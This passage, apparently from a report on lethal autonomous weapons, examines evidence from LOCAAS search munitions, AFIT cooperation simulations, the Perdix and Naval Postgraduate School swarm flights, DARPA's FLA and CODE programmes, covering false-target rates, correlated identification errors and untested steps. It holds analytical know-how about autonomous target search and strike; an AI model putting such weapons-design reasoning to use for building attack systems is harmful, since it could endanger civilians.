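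It also increases the effect of delay. If the launcher has twice as long to drive away, the munitions must search four times the area, and *x* is four times as large.

A low rate of wrong attacks is hard to prove in flight. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.005 per square kilometre, testers would have to search about 600 square kilometres without a single wrong attack. That would take more than five LOCAAS flights, each covering its full search area over ground that resembles the battlefield. In 2005 *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported five successful LOCAAS flights in total, and the October flight that year lasted only about 15 minutes. The campaigns with a carried seeker were therefore the more important part of the plan.

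### What a second look can and cannot do

A hypothetical example illustrates the problem. Suppose a search area contains one real target and 100 similar objects, and there are enough munitions to inspect them all. The software recognises 95 percent of targets and mistakes only 2 percent of other objects for targets.

On average the munitions make 0.95 correct attacks (1 × 0.95) and 2 wrong ones (100 × 0.02), so 68 percent of the attacks are wrong (2 out of 2.95), although the software is right about each object at least 95 percent of the time. Better recognition of the real target would barely help, because even if the software never missed it, two attacks in three would still hit something else. Wrong attacks are this common because there are 100 similar objects in the area. If there were only one, about 2 percent of attacks would be wrong. Harpy largely avoids the problem because few other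 things transmit like the radar it is looking for.

A cooperative system can require a second munition to examine the object and agree before either attacks. If the second munition's errors are independent of the first's, both will recognise the real target about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Both will mistake any given other object for the target only 0.04 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.02), which makes 0.04 wrong attacks over the 100 objects. The share of attacks that are wrong falls from 68 to about 4 percent, while the chance of missing the real target rises from 5 to about 10 percent. The drop in wrong attacks far outweighs the added misses, and it is one of the best arguments for letting munitions cooperate.

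But this improvement depends on the two munitions' errors having nothing to do with each other. Munitions from the same factory carry the same sensor and run the same software, trained or programmed with the same examples. If the first mistakes a certain kind of cement lorry for a missile launcher, the second probably will too. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second confirms every error of the first, there are again 2 wrong attacks for 0.95 correct ones, and the wrong share stays at 68 percent. The two matching reports may still reassure an operator.

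Real cases lie in between, and the share of wrong attacks rises quickly as the two looks make more of the same mistakes. If the second look repeats one in ten of the first look's mistakes, the number of wrong attacks is 0.2 and about 18 percent of all attacks are wrong, more than four times the share with independent errors. A claim that a second look helps therefore has to rest on a measurement of how often both looks fail on the same object. A different viewing angle should help, and a different type of sensor should help more. A second identical munition that flies in from the same direction a few seconds later may add very little.

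### Cooperation in simulation

The Air Force paid for research on this kind of cooperation while LOCAAS was still in development. A series of officers at AFIT wrote theses on whether search munitions would do better if they shared what they found, and the results were less encouraging than one might expect.

Gillen modified the program that Lockheed Martin used to estimate the effectiveness of LOCAAS so that the munitions could cooperate. When one found a target, it sent the target's position and type to the others before attacking. Each of the others then applied a rule to determine whether to leave its search path and attack the same target or keep searching. Sending more than one munition could be useful because a small warhead doesn't always destroy what it hits.

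Eight munitions searched about 300 square kilometres that contained eight real targets, two other vehicles and scattered clutter. The recognition software identified targets correctly 95 percent of the time, and the false target attack rate was 0.0053 per square kilometre. Gillen varied the chance that a hit destroyed the target (50 or 80 percent) and the spacing of the targets (close together or far apart). He tuned the decision rule for each of the four combinations and ran every setting 200 times with different random numbers.

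Cooperation improved the overall score by 5 to 7 percent. But this score is an average of four measures, including one that counts every hit on a real target and another that counts a lethal hit even if the target was already dead. The number of *different* targets destroyed, which would matter most to an army, barely changed. In the best case, with the weaker warhead and targets close together, it rose from 2.70 to 2.81, or 4 percent. With the same warhead and scattered targets, it fell from 2.72 to 2.70, because munitions that went to help with a known target left part of the area unsearched. A better warhead made far more difference than cooperation. With clustered targets, it raised the number destroyed from 2.70 to 4.13 without any communication.

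Cooperation did help when the warhead was weak and, to a lesser extent, when the software missed real targets, since a second munition might recognise what the first had passed over. It could not make up for a high rate of attacks on false targets. A munition that mistook a lorry for a launcher called others to the lorry, and the more error-prone the software was, the more likely they were to attack it too. Gillen therefore suggested that designers tune the software to avoid false alarms, even if it misses more real targets, and rely on cooperation to find some of those.

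His result also depended on tuning the rule to the scenario, and on a real battlefield nobody knows in advance whether the targets are clustered. When he used a rule tuned for one scenario in another, the gain shrank to between zero and 2 percent, and sometimes the group did worse than munitions working independently.

Gillen criticised an earlier RAND study, which had found a definite benefit from cooperation, for including no false targets. Without them, every message between the munitions was true, so sharing information could only appear to help. In his own model, he assumed that each munition could always identify exactly which target another one meant, which left out errors in handing over targets between drones.

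A year later Dunkel compared three groups of eight munitions. In the first, each munition worked alone. In the second, they cooperated on attacks, roughly as Gillen's had. In the third, they also cooperated on identification, so that an object needed more than one look before any munition could attack it. Dunkel started from a different Air Force simulation, in which the aircraft had never misidentified anything, so he first had to add identification errors.

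In his first round, Dunkel tuned the munitions to maximise a score that gave points for hits, with double points for important targets, so they attacked the same few targets repeatedly. With the more lethal warhead and a false target attack rate of 0.005, munitions that worked alone destroyed 2.53 targets on average, those that shared attacks destroyed 1.32, and those that also shared identification destroyed 1.23. The cooperating munitions did badly at the mission even though they scored well. For a second round, with the weaker warhead, Dunkel corrected some of the calculations and tuned the munitions to destroy many targets while making few wrong attacks.

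| False target attack rate (per km²) | Alone: targets destroyed / wrong attacks | Shared attack: targets destroyed / wrong attacks | Shared identification and attack: targets destroyed / wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 / 0 | 1.93 / 0 | 1.89 / 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 / 1.28 | 1.49 / 0.88 | 1.76 / 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 / 2.35 | 1.32 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 / 3.72 | 0 / 0 | 1.78 / 0.41 |

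With no false targets on the field, munitions using either kind of cooperation destroyed slightly fewer targets than munitions working alone, because checking targets took time away from the search and brought no benefit. The search paths also overlapped by half, so two munitions could find and attack the same target without communicating, which gave those working alone some of the benefits of cooperation.

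As the rate rose, sharing attacks alone became the worst option. The last row has two zeros because, at that rate, so many munitions would have followed each other to false targets that the tuning procedure produced a rule under which they never attacked anything.

Shared identification did much better. At the highest rate, it cut wrong attacks from 3.72 to 0.41 and raised the number of targets destroyed from 1.39 to 1.78, because munitions not used on lorries were still available when a real target appeared. Dunkel called the ability of cooperative classification to tell non-targets from real targets "remarkable".

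Much of that ability, though, comes from assuming that the munitions make independent errors, as in the invented example. Whenever a simulated munition looked at an object, the program drew a new random number to decide whether it identified the object correctly. A munition mistook one false target in five for a real one, so two munitions would both be wrong only once in 25 times, which explains most of the improvement. The simulation could not represent a cement lorry that fools every copy of the software. Dunkel himself pointed out that the real chance of a correct identification would depend on the viewing angle, which his random draws ignored. He also gave the munitions perfect communication and targets that never moved.

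Some of the gain may also come from looking twice rather than from cooperation. Dunkel's rule let the same munition take the extra look on a second pass, but he did not test lone munitions that circled back to check before they attacked. A group can look twice without turning an aircraft around, and from two directions at once, but the simulation doesn't show how much this helps.

In later AFIT simulations, described in Gozaydin's *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2003), cooperation significantly reduced both the number of false attacks and the number of targets destroyed. A commander firing near a village would judge that tradeoff very differently from one firing into an empty desert.

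Park's *Analysis for Cooperative Behavior Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* compared a simplified simulation with exact mathematical solutions. Such a comparison can show that a program calculates correctly, but not whether two real seekers make the same mistakes. That depends on the sensors and the landscape, and the way to test it is to fly both seekers over the same lorries from different sides and count how often both are wrong about the same one.

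## Perdix, the Naval Postgraduate School flights and Fast Lightweight Autonomy

In the LOCAAS tests, one aircraft searched for, identified and attacked targets on a military range. Three unarmed American programmes of the mid-2010s tested other parts of the mission. The Naval Postgraduate School in California flew fifty small aircraft together, and a Pentagon office released about a hundred tiny drones, called Perdix, that divided a task among themselves. Fast Lightweight Autonomy, one of the two DARPA programmes that Russell cited in 2015, flew single quadcopters through woods and buildings without a pilot or satellite navigation. None of the three required a group of drones to find an unknown object and agree on what it was.

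### Fifty aircraft and two operators

On 27 August 2015 a team at the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 foam aircraft at once over Camp Roberts, an army post in California. The team's previous record was 30, set five weeks earlier, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016), the engineers' own account, reports that they launched 51 aircraft because one behaved oddly and someone had to take it out of the group and land it by hand. The other 50 were in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

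Those minutes took a lot of work on the ground. The team prepared 68 aircraft because it had learned to expect only three in four to be fit to fly, and it allowed nearly four hours to check them at three stations working in parallel. Launching took another 28 minutes. Each aircraft could fly for about 50 minutes, so the first ones had used more than half their endurance before the whole group was in the air.

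The software on the aircraft made fairly few decisions. Planners had put the aircraft in two stacks of 25 and given each aircraft its own altitude, 15 metres from the next, to prevent collisions. Each aircraft broadcast its satellite-navigation position to the rest ten times a second. The aircraft cooperated by following a leader. The software on each one picked the highest member of its group as leader, then steered for a point at a set distance from it. Chung and colleagues listed searching as a swarm, assigning several targets and even collision avoidance as subjects for further research.

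The Naval Postgraduate School's radio measurements are probably the most useful result for anyone planning a real search. When half the aircraft were flying and half were still waiting on the ground, almost no messages got through between the two groups. Once all 50 were flying, messages between the two stacks arrived less often than messages within a stack. Follow-the-leader flight can still work under these conditions, because a follower needs messages only from its own leader and the software can project the leader's last known course forward. A search divided between the stacks would suffer more, since each stack would often lack information about what the other had covered.

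The other problem was the operators' workload. In earlier flights the team had found that a person using ordinary controls could manage no more than five or six aircraft at a time. Chung and colleagues divided the work by function between two operators. One watched the health of all the aircraft, while the other gave commands to whole groups. The usual approach of giving each operator a share of the aircraft would have required about ten people for 50 aircraft. Sanders (2017), in the US Army monograph *Drone Swarms*, writes that "one operator" controlled the flight, but the Navy's release gives two. Neither figure includes the crews who prepared, launched and recovered the aircraft.

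Two people could manage 50 aircraft partly because the flight required few judgements. If every aircraft had sent one possible target a minute for approval, the operator would have had just over a second for each. Researchers are still measuring how much of a swarm a person can follow. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), volunteers watched seven-second clips of a simulated flock in which one drone vanished, and had to name its colour. DARPA's later OFFSET programme, the subject of *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), put one commander in charge of a mixed swarm of ground and air robots.

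Defense Daily reported that in February 2017 the school went on to simulated combat, flying ten of its aircraft against ten that ran algorithms from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Each aircraft tried to get behind an opponent, and an "arbitrator" ruled on whether the attack had succeeded. The aircraft had to respond to an enemy manoeuvring against them, which is much harder than following a leader, but they did not have to distinguish that enemy from bystanders.

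### Perdix and the "collective organism"

The Perdix drone has a wingspan of 30 centimetres and weighs 290 grams. MIT engineering students designed the original version, and the university's Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use from 2013. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters ejected 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, a Navy test range in California, according to the Department of Defense.

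The official figures roughly agree. NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake*, the test range's account, gives "more than 100" drones and the date 25 October, while DVIDS's *Perdix Swarm Demo Oct. 2016* (2017), the military's video archive entry, gives 26 October. In the CBS television report, 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*, a voice on the range calls out 104. The one clearly false claim is a NAVAIR engineer's statement that the event was more than three times larger than any known swarm launch, since it was about twice the size of the Camp Roberts flight. CBS made the narrower and more plausible claim that it would be more than three times larger than anything the Perdix team had done before.

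The Department of Defense said the test confirmed the design's reliability at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, but published no failure count with that statement. That count would be more useful than knowing whether there were 103 or 104 drones. A month earlier, Will Roper, director of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, had been more cautious. He told reporters that his office needed many more drops before it could give the Air Force a reliability rating, according to Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers* (2016). If the rating was low, he said, Perdix would be a poor match for a critical mission in which it had to find a target quickly.

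Roper called the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making". The process he described to CBS was more ordinary than that phrase suggests. Each drone radioed its position and what it was doing to the others, many times a second at first, until the group settled on a good enough division of labour. When people told the drones to fly down a road as a team, the software worked out which drone would do what. Perdix was a swarm in the sense that it had no leader and could carry on after losing any drone.

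The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* compares the operator to a sports coach. Operators call "plays", such as surveying a field, and the drones work out how to run them but cannot change them. People therefore chose the mission, and the software divided the work among the drones. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* reports that the drones flew in a line, a horseshoe and a circle in the video the Pentagon released. CBS also described an order to patrol three square miles. The published accounts of the test do not mention the drones detecting or identifying anything, and Defense One reported that the programme's focus was surveillance, not attack.

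Both projects are decent evidence that the hardware would be cheap. The Naval Postgraduate School aimed to spend no more than $1,000 on each aircraft, excluding labour. Roper said that anyone could order the components of a Perdix and build one, and his office hoped to buy batches of up to 1,000.

### Why staying together is easier than agreeing

In 1987 the computer animator Craig Reynolds produced lifelike flocks from three rules. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the average speed and direction of those nearby, and heads towards their middle. No bird needs to know the shape of the flock or how many others are in it.

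Such rules work because each one corrects errors as they arise. If a drone drifts to the left, the middle of its neighbours is to its right, so the third rule turns it back. If a drone crashes, the others stop including it in their averages and the gap closes. Rules of roughly this kind can produce "adaptive formation flying" and "self-healing", two of the behaviours the Pentagon listed for Perdix. Dividing up a road needs slightly more complex rules. For instance, each drone might claim the nearest free stretch and give way to any drone that is closer.

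Flocking also tolerates bad information. A drone that misses one message will get another a fraction of a second later, and if one neighbour is flying north and another north-east, it can use a heading between the two. Drones can't average their answers in this way when they disagree about whether an object is a tank or a tractor.

Suppose two drones report tanks 20 metres apart. The group must decide whether they have seen one tank or two. If it counts two tanks as one, it may fail to attack the second, and if it counts one tank as two, it may send a hunter after a tank that has already been destroyed. The drones may also disagree about what they saw. If one reports a tank and the other reports the same object as a tractor, at least one of them is wrong.

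A drone can also count the same sighting twice if another drone relays it. Suppose that tanks and tractors are equally common, and that drone A's software calculates a 70 percent probability that an object is a tank. Drone B has not seen the object but passes the report on, so drone C receives it twice. If C's software treats these as two independent sightings, the odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9, and the probability rises from 70 to 84 percent, although only one camera saw the object. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each report with the drone that made it. Flocking does not have this problem, because receiving the same position twice does not change the position.

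Field experiments did combine formation flying with recognition, but not until several years after these flights. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019) describes experiments in which 21 aircraft flew in formation and recognised and tracked targets. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had demonstrated this combination before in one system for fixed-wing swarms. A first demonstration in 2019 fits Russell's "years, not decades" well, but fits his "just" less well.

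### Fast Lightweight Autonomy

The Naval Postgraduate School's aircraft relied on satellite navigation. DARPA wanted small drones that could fly without it. DARPA's *Zoom in, Zoom out* (2014) called for a drone small enough to fit through an open window and able to fly at up to 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) through cluttered buildings with no pilot and no outside help. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025), a review of the tests, gives the other targets: a range of one kilometre, missions of ten minutes, and 20 watts for all the computing on board. Three teams received the same basic quadcopter and added their own sensors and software.

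DARPA's *FLA Program Takes Flight* (2016) reported that the programme's quadcopters had edged their way around obstacles and reached 20 metres per second, but these were separate achievements. The speed runs confirmed that the airframe could carry its sensors that fast, while the drones that avoided obstacles by themselves flew slowly. There were also several crashes.

Speed is hard because a drone has to be able to stop within the space it has already mapped, in case there is a wall just beyond. If it can brake at *a* and has mapped a distance *d* ahead, its top safe speed is

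*v* = √(2*ad*)

For example, a drone that can brake at 5 metres per second squared can safely fly at 10 metres per second if it has mapped 10 metres ahead. To double its speed, it has to map four times as far. In *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (2017), the University of Pennsylvania team explained that the time needed to plan a path limited the size of the drone's map, and therefore its speed. The drone reached 7 metres per second in an empty warehouse aisle.

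The same team had trouble tracking the drone's position. Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its movement by following visual details, such as edges and corners, from one camera frame to the next, but small errors add up. In the laboratory, the Pennsylvania drone's estimate drifted by about 1 percent of the distance flown. The drift was worse in the warehouse because the smooth floor offered few details to follow. When the drone moved sideways from one aisle into another, it lost every detail it had been tracking, and the new ones were too far away to judge their distance. On some runs, drift made the drone miss its goal.

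If two drones in a swarm each fly a kilometre and their position estimates drift by 1 percent in opposite directions, they will report the same tank at two positions 20 metres apart. A swarm without satellite navigation could therefore mistake one tank for two even if every drone recognised it correctly.

Norton and Yanco give the results of all four experiments in the first phase. A run counted as reaching the goal if the drone came within about 12 metres of the target object.

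| Experiment | Course | Reached the goal | Also returned to start | Highest average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Mock warehouse | 71 of 120 (59%) | Not required | 8.5 m/s |
| November 2016 | Open ground and trees | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 (14%) | 5.5 m/s |
| January 2017 | Woods and structures | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 (15%) | 20 m/s reached |
| May 2017 | Woods, tarmac and a building interior | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 (8%) | 7.5 m/s |

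The falling percentages show how quickly success drops when a mission combines conditions that a drone can handle one at a time. In the last experiment, the drone had to get through dense scrub, cross bright tarmac, enter a dim building, find the target and come back. The courses got harder each time, so the lower percentages don't mean that the software got worse.

DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) described the same final tests more favorably, reporting that at least one team completed the mission in each morning and afternoon session. That is compatible with 23 successes in 303 attempts. It also reported that some drones stopped and hovered for no obvious reason. One got close to its target in a clearing, then took a wrong turn and kept flying away until a safety pilot took over. Others hit trees or the side of the hangar, sometimes too fast for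 the pilot to intervene.

The pilots were there only for safety, but people gave each drone the direction and distance to the goal, a satellite picture and photographs of the target object. Between runs, the teams adjusted their software and replaced broken aircraft. The target was a red vehicle or a red barrel, both very easy to pick out in a wood. Norton and Yanco state that the programme concentrated on navigation rather than search.

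Later flights achieved more. *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight* (Mohta, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports speeds above 18 metres per second from the Pennsylvania group. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes the second phase, held in a mock town in Georgia. A Pennsylvania drone flew in through an upstairs window with inches to spare, found the stairs and left by the ground-floor door. A drone from MIT and Draper Laboratory used onboard neural networks to recognise roads, buildings and cars, and marked the cars on a soldier's handheld map. It could explore an unfamiliar place and label an object "car", but a person decided what to do with that information. Each team flew its own missions in this phase, so there are no success rates to compare with the earlier ones.

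### What a small drone could recognise in 2015

Image recognition improved greatly in the year of Russell's comment. In ImageNet, the standard contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, with five guesses for each photograph. Microsoft's winning entry in 2015 missed about 3.6 percent of them, compared with about 5 percent for a person who had practised the task. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told 60 Minutes that machines had become better than humans at image recognition about five years earlier. On ImageNet, this happened about three years later than he said.

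The contest was also much easier than a searching drone's job. Photographers usually point the camera at something and put it near the middle of the frame. A drone's camera points mostly at nothing of interest, so the software first has to check whether there is anything to label. Branches may hide half of a vehicle, and the rest looks unfamiliar from above because most of these programs were trained on photographs taken at ground level.

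Then there is the size of the target in the picture. Take a drone at 500 metres whose camera looks straight down, covers 60 degrees and is 1,920 pixels across. Each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a seven-metre tank is some 23 pixels long. Many recognition networks of the time took in pictures only 224 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the whole frame to fit, the tank is less than three pixels long and there is nothing left to recognise. To keep the detail, it has to cut a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels into about 45 pieces and examine each one. (The drone could fly lower or zoom in, but then it would see less ground and the search would take longer.)

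A small aircraft's computer could not do this quickly. Microsoft's network needed about 11 billion multiplications for a single small picture, or roughly 500 billion for all 45 pieces. Researchers ran such networks on graphics processors that could draw more than 200 watts. A Fast Lightweight Autonomy drone had 20 watts for everything, including its mapping and path planning. Chung and colleagues compared the computer on their aircraft to a modern smartphone. Smaller networks could run on such machines but were usually less accurate. More pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm, which raises the expected number of wrong attacks.

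In a separate demonstration in the CBS report, an air robot and a ground robot searched a mock village for the correspondent, David Martin, and recognised his face. They also aimed a weapon on a missile boat under the supervision of an officer, whose permission would have been required for a launch. This was closer to passing a target from a searcher to a weapon than anything Perdix did, but it took a lot of preparation. The developers had collected about 50,000 photographs of Martin beforehand. They put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 10,000, a rate that could still produce false matches in a crowd.

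### What has changed by 2026

Navigation has improved most clearly. According to Norton and Yanco, almost all drones now estimate their movement by combining camera images with motion-sensor data. Skydio's commercial drones use similar techniques to avoid obstacles and have top speeds of up to 20 metres per second, and Shield AI's Nova 2 explores and maps the inside of unfamiliar buildings. But Norton and Yanco wrote in 2025 that no commercial drone had fully achieved the programme's aim of reaching a distant goal using only magnetic north and a satellite picture.

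Low-power chips have also removed much of the computing limit, so small drones can now detect and follow people and vehicles in live video without sending it to the ground. Recognising a particular military vehicle under a camouflage net still depends on suitable training pictures of it.

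## DARPA's CODE programme, which joined search, allocation and simulated attack

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme (CODE) tried to combine the group flight of the Naval Postgraduate School and Perdix drones, which did not have to find anything, with the target-finding ability of LOCAAS, which flew alone. From 2014 to 2019 it funded software with which a team of aircraft could search for targets, divide the work among its members and keep going after losing contact with the commander. Up to six real aircraft flew in the tests, but the targets, enemy defences and attacks were simulated.

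### What DARPA wanted

DARPA asked companies for CODE proposals in April 2014, a year before Russell cited the programme in *Nature*. It gave its reasons in a notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015). Existing drones needed large crews and could hardly react to changes on their own. They also relied on distant support for navigation and targeting, even when another aircraft nearby might have helped. Making each drone harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible.

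DARPA proposed new software for aircraft the armed forces already had. An aircraft with a long-range sensor would locate a target and guide a less capable one until the second aircraft's own sensor could detect the target. This is the handover from searcher to hunter. The notice listed cruise missiles among the aircraft that might take part. Several aircraft could also look at one object from different angles to identify it better, much like the second look that Dunkel had simulated for search munitions.

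In DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), the programme manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, compared the aircraft to wolves that "hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication". The aircraft would "find, track, identify and engage targets" under one human supervisor, who could command six or more at a time. The software would recommend what the team should do, and the supervisor would approve or refuse the recommendation, or send the team to collect more data. If the supervisor had to approve each attack, CODE would have produced a semi-autonomous weapon.

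A year later, the supervisor's approval had become optional. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air Systems* (2016) describes a commander who circles some aircraft on a screen, names them "Group 1", circles part of the map and orders Group 1 to search it. The software divides the area among those aircraft and gives their earlier jobs to the rest of the team. Depending on rules set before the mission, it either carries out the new plan at once or waits for the commander's approval. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to leave decisions on air strikes to people, but that would be a matter of policy, since the software could carry out its plans with or without approval.

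### Schedule and cost

The original plan had three phases, for design, first flights and a full mission, and was to end in late 2018. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) puts the contractors' share at $54.3 million over the three phases. DARPA finished in spring 2019, only a few months late. The yearly sums in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) and in the 2017, 2018 and 2019 editions of the same budget document add up to about $131 million, counting planned spending for 2015 and 2019. (The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the second may include test ranges and other government costs.)

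The first phase took place in simulation. The teams selected about 20 behaviours for the aircraft. The 2017 budget document lists some of the algorithms under consideration, which would reassign targets in order of priority after losses, coordinate searches using different types of sensor, help aircraft navigate together without satellites, and keep messages very short. In 2016 DARPA hired Lockheed Martin, which had built LOCAAS, and Raytheon to lead the second phase, with six smaller companies supplying technology.

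CODE finished nearly on time, which is decent evidence for Russell's view that the parts only had to be combined. DARPA had also told companies in its notice that mature ideas, already tested in a relevant setting, were more likely to interest the CODE team. But the teams spent much of the programme developing the algorithms for cooperation, so those were hardly ready in 2015.

### The flights, from two aircraft to six

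In budget year 2017 the programme used two real aircraft and four virtual ones to test basic functions, including flying in formation, navigating without satellites and processing sensor data on board. Tests that combine real aircraft with simulated aircraft, targets or threats are called live and virtual tests, and they let engineers try out a larger team than they could afford to fly. The real aircraft were RQ-23 Tigersharks, slow drones that stood in for the faster aircraft DARPA had in mind.

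Ledé said in DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) that these flights had exceeded their objectives. But the flights were only meant to "stand up the infrastructure" for later tests of cooperation. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

The flights of budget year 2018 covered much more of the mission. According to DARPA's 2019 budget document, a single commander could plan a mission, add objectives and flight restrictions, and authorise attacks on simulated targets. The functions demonstrated included searching with cameras, infrared sensors and radio receivers, merging several aircraft's tracks of a target, striking together and assessing the damage. These functions cover nearly every step of a search-and-strike mission, but they may not yet have run as one sequence. DARPA had planned an "end-to-end" mission for that year, but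 it reported only "mission scenarios" and listed the end-to-end mission again in its plans for 2019.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A commander gave objectives to up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft, which navigated, searched, located targets and engaged them. Some targets were in the plan and others appeared during the mission, and a simulated air-defence network protected them. For extended periods the aircraft had no satellite navigation or radio contact with the commander.

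The final demonstration took place at Yuma in February 2019. Six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft, according to DARPA (2019), while a network built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the simulated part of the battle. In four runs, the test team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA's plan called for limited advance knowledge of where the opposing side was and how it would fight. DARPA reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives even when communications and satellite navigation were down.

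### When the link to the commander fails

Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed the programme by then, said its most challenging part was getting the aircraft to work together in degraded conditions. Before CODE, a drone that lost contact with its operators went back to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the aircraft kept to the commander's objectives, shared information and adapted their plan as the situation changed.

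Suppose a commander sends four aircraft to search four valleys for a missile launcher. Jamming cuts the commander's link, and enemy fire destroys the aircraft over the third valley. Under the old arrangement, the other three keep to their programmed routes and the third valley goes unsearched. With software like CODE's, when messages from the lost aircraft stop, one of the survivors adds the third valley to its route. If another aircraft then finds a launcher, the group can determine which member is best placed to attack.

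This depends on the aircraft still being able to communicate with one another, and jamming can break those links as well. CODE's developers prepared for this by keeping messages short and having aircraft relay them. DARPA reported that the team cooperated with "minimal communication", but did not report how many messages it lost or at what point cooperation broke down. Those figures would be important, because the Naval Postgraduate School's aircraft had lost messages even without an enemy.

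If a target first appears after the communications link has failed, the commander cannot have selected it. An aircraft that attacks it is acting as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if the commander approved every earlier attack. DARPA reported that CODE aircraft engaged pop-up targets in scenarios without communications, so the simulation probably included attacks of this kind. It did not say whether the commander had authorised them in advance. Such permission could only have covered a type of target or an area, since nobody yet knew of the particular target.

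### What the tests left out

| Step | In the tests of 2018 and 2019 | Left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | Real aircraft flew without satellite navigation | Flight at the planned aircraft's speed |
| Search | Real and virtual aircraft searched as a team | Finding real, hidden vehicles |
| Detect and identify | The simulation supplied the targets | Recognising real objects |
| Decide | The commander set objectives and could authorise attacks | Judging a real scene with civilians in it |
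| Allocate | Software divided the work and revised the plan | Coping with a real sensor's mistakes |
| Attack | Aircraft engaged simulated targets | Guidance onto a real object |
| Assess | Software assessed attacks on simulated targets | Telling a damaged tank from a destroyed one |

Recognition is the most important gap in the evidence. A camera over the Arizona desert cannot see a virtual missile launcher, so the simulation had to supply the sighting. The tests could show how the team responded to a sighting, but not how often its sensors would produce a correct one. The Tigersharks did carry real sensors, and DARPA lists camera and infrared search among the functions demonstrated, so they may have looked for real objects on some flights. But DARPA's published accounts give no detection rates and no false target attack rate. They also describe the 2018 aircraft as able to "navigate, search,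 localize, and engage", which leaves out identifying targets, a part of the programme's goal, though that may only be loose wording in a press release.

Without recognition errors, the allocation results are also less informative. If every target on the allocation software's list is real and correctly labelled, the software only has to weigh distances, priorities and the aircraft available. DARPA did not disclose whether the CODE simulation included civilian vehicles or decoys. If the simulation left them out, Gillen's objection that the RAND study had no false targets also applies to CODE.

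The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to carry CODE, and the testers scaled the simulated threats to match. This is a sensible way to test decisions, because if a missile battery's range shrinks by the same factor as the aircraft's speed, a slow aircraft spends as long within range as a fast one would at full scale, and the software has the same time to react. But sensors and radios work better at shorter distances. At a tenth of the distance, a vehicle looks ten times as long in the same camera's picture, and a radio signal in open air is 100 times as strong. If the testers also shortened the distances between the aircraft and their targets, or among the aircraft, they made seeing and communicating easier than in a real mission.

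Four runs are also too few to establish reliability. Even if all four succeeded and were equally hard, a system that worked only 47 percent of the time would produce four successes about once in 20 tries (0.47 to the fourth power). DARPA planned an independent modelling study of the final software, which could have covered far more runs but, like the LOCAAS simulations, could not have measured how often the real sensors make mistakes.

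### The software after 2019

When DARPA's part in CODE ended, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops and supports the Navy's aircraft, took full ownership of the software later in 2019, according to The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI Brain*. CODE did not become a weapon at that point. NAVAIR offered the other services the software and a place to develop it, and Wierzbanowski expected them to build on DARPA's work and add whatever they needed.

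On 28 October 2020, General Atomics, the maker of the Predator, used CODE to fly its jet-powered Avenger drone for more than two hours without ordinary pilot input, according to the company's aircraft business (GA-ASI 2020). The engineers had added behaviours for finding other aircraft, and an operator gave a search objective to a team of six Avengers, five of them virtual. The flight showed that the software could control a jet in addition to the slow Tigershark, but with only one real aircraft, it involved less real cooperation than the tests at Yuma.

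In January 2022 the company again flew one real Avenger with five simulated ones. The six aircraft used a simulated network of infrared sensors to search for and follow an artificial adversary, according to GA-ASI (2022). A flight that September used a real infrared sensor, which finds aircraft by their heat. GA-ASI's *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* describes a smaller role for CODE in this flight. CODE and a standard message format carried information between the sensor and a separate program trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. This appears to be the latest publicly reported flight to use CODE by name.

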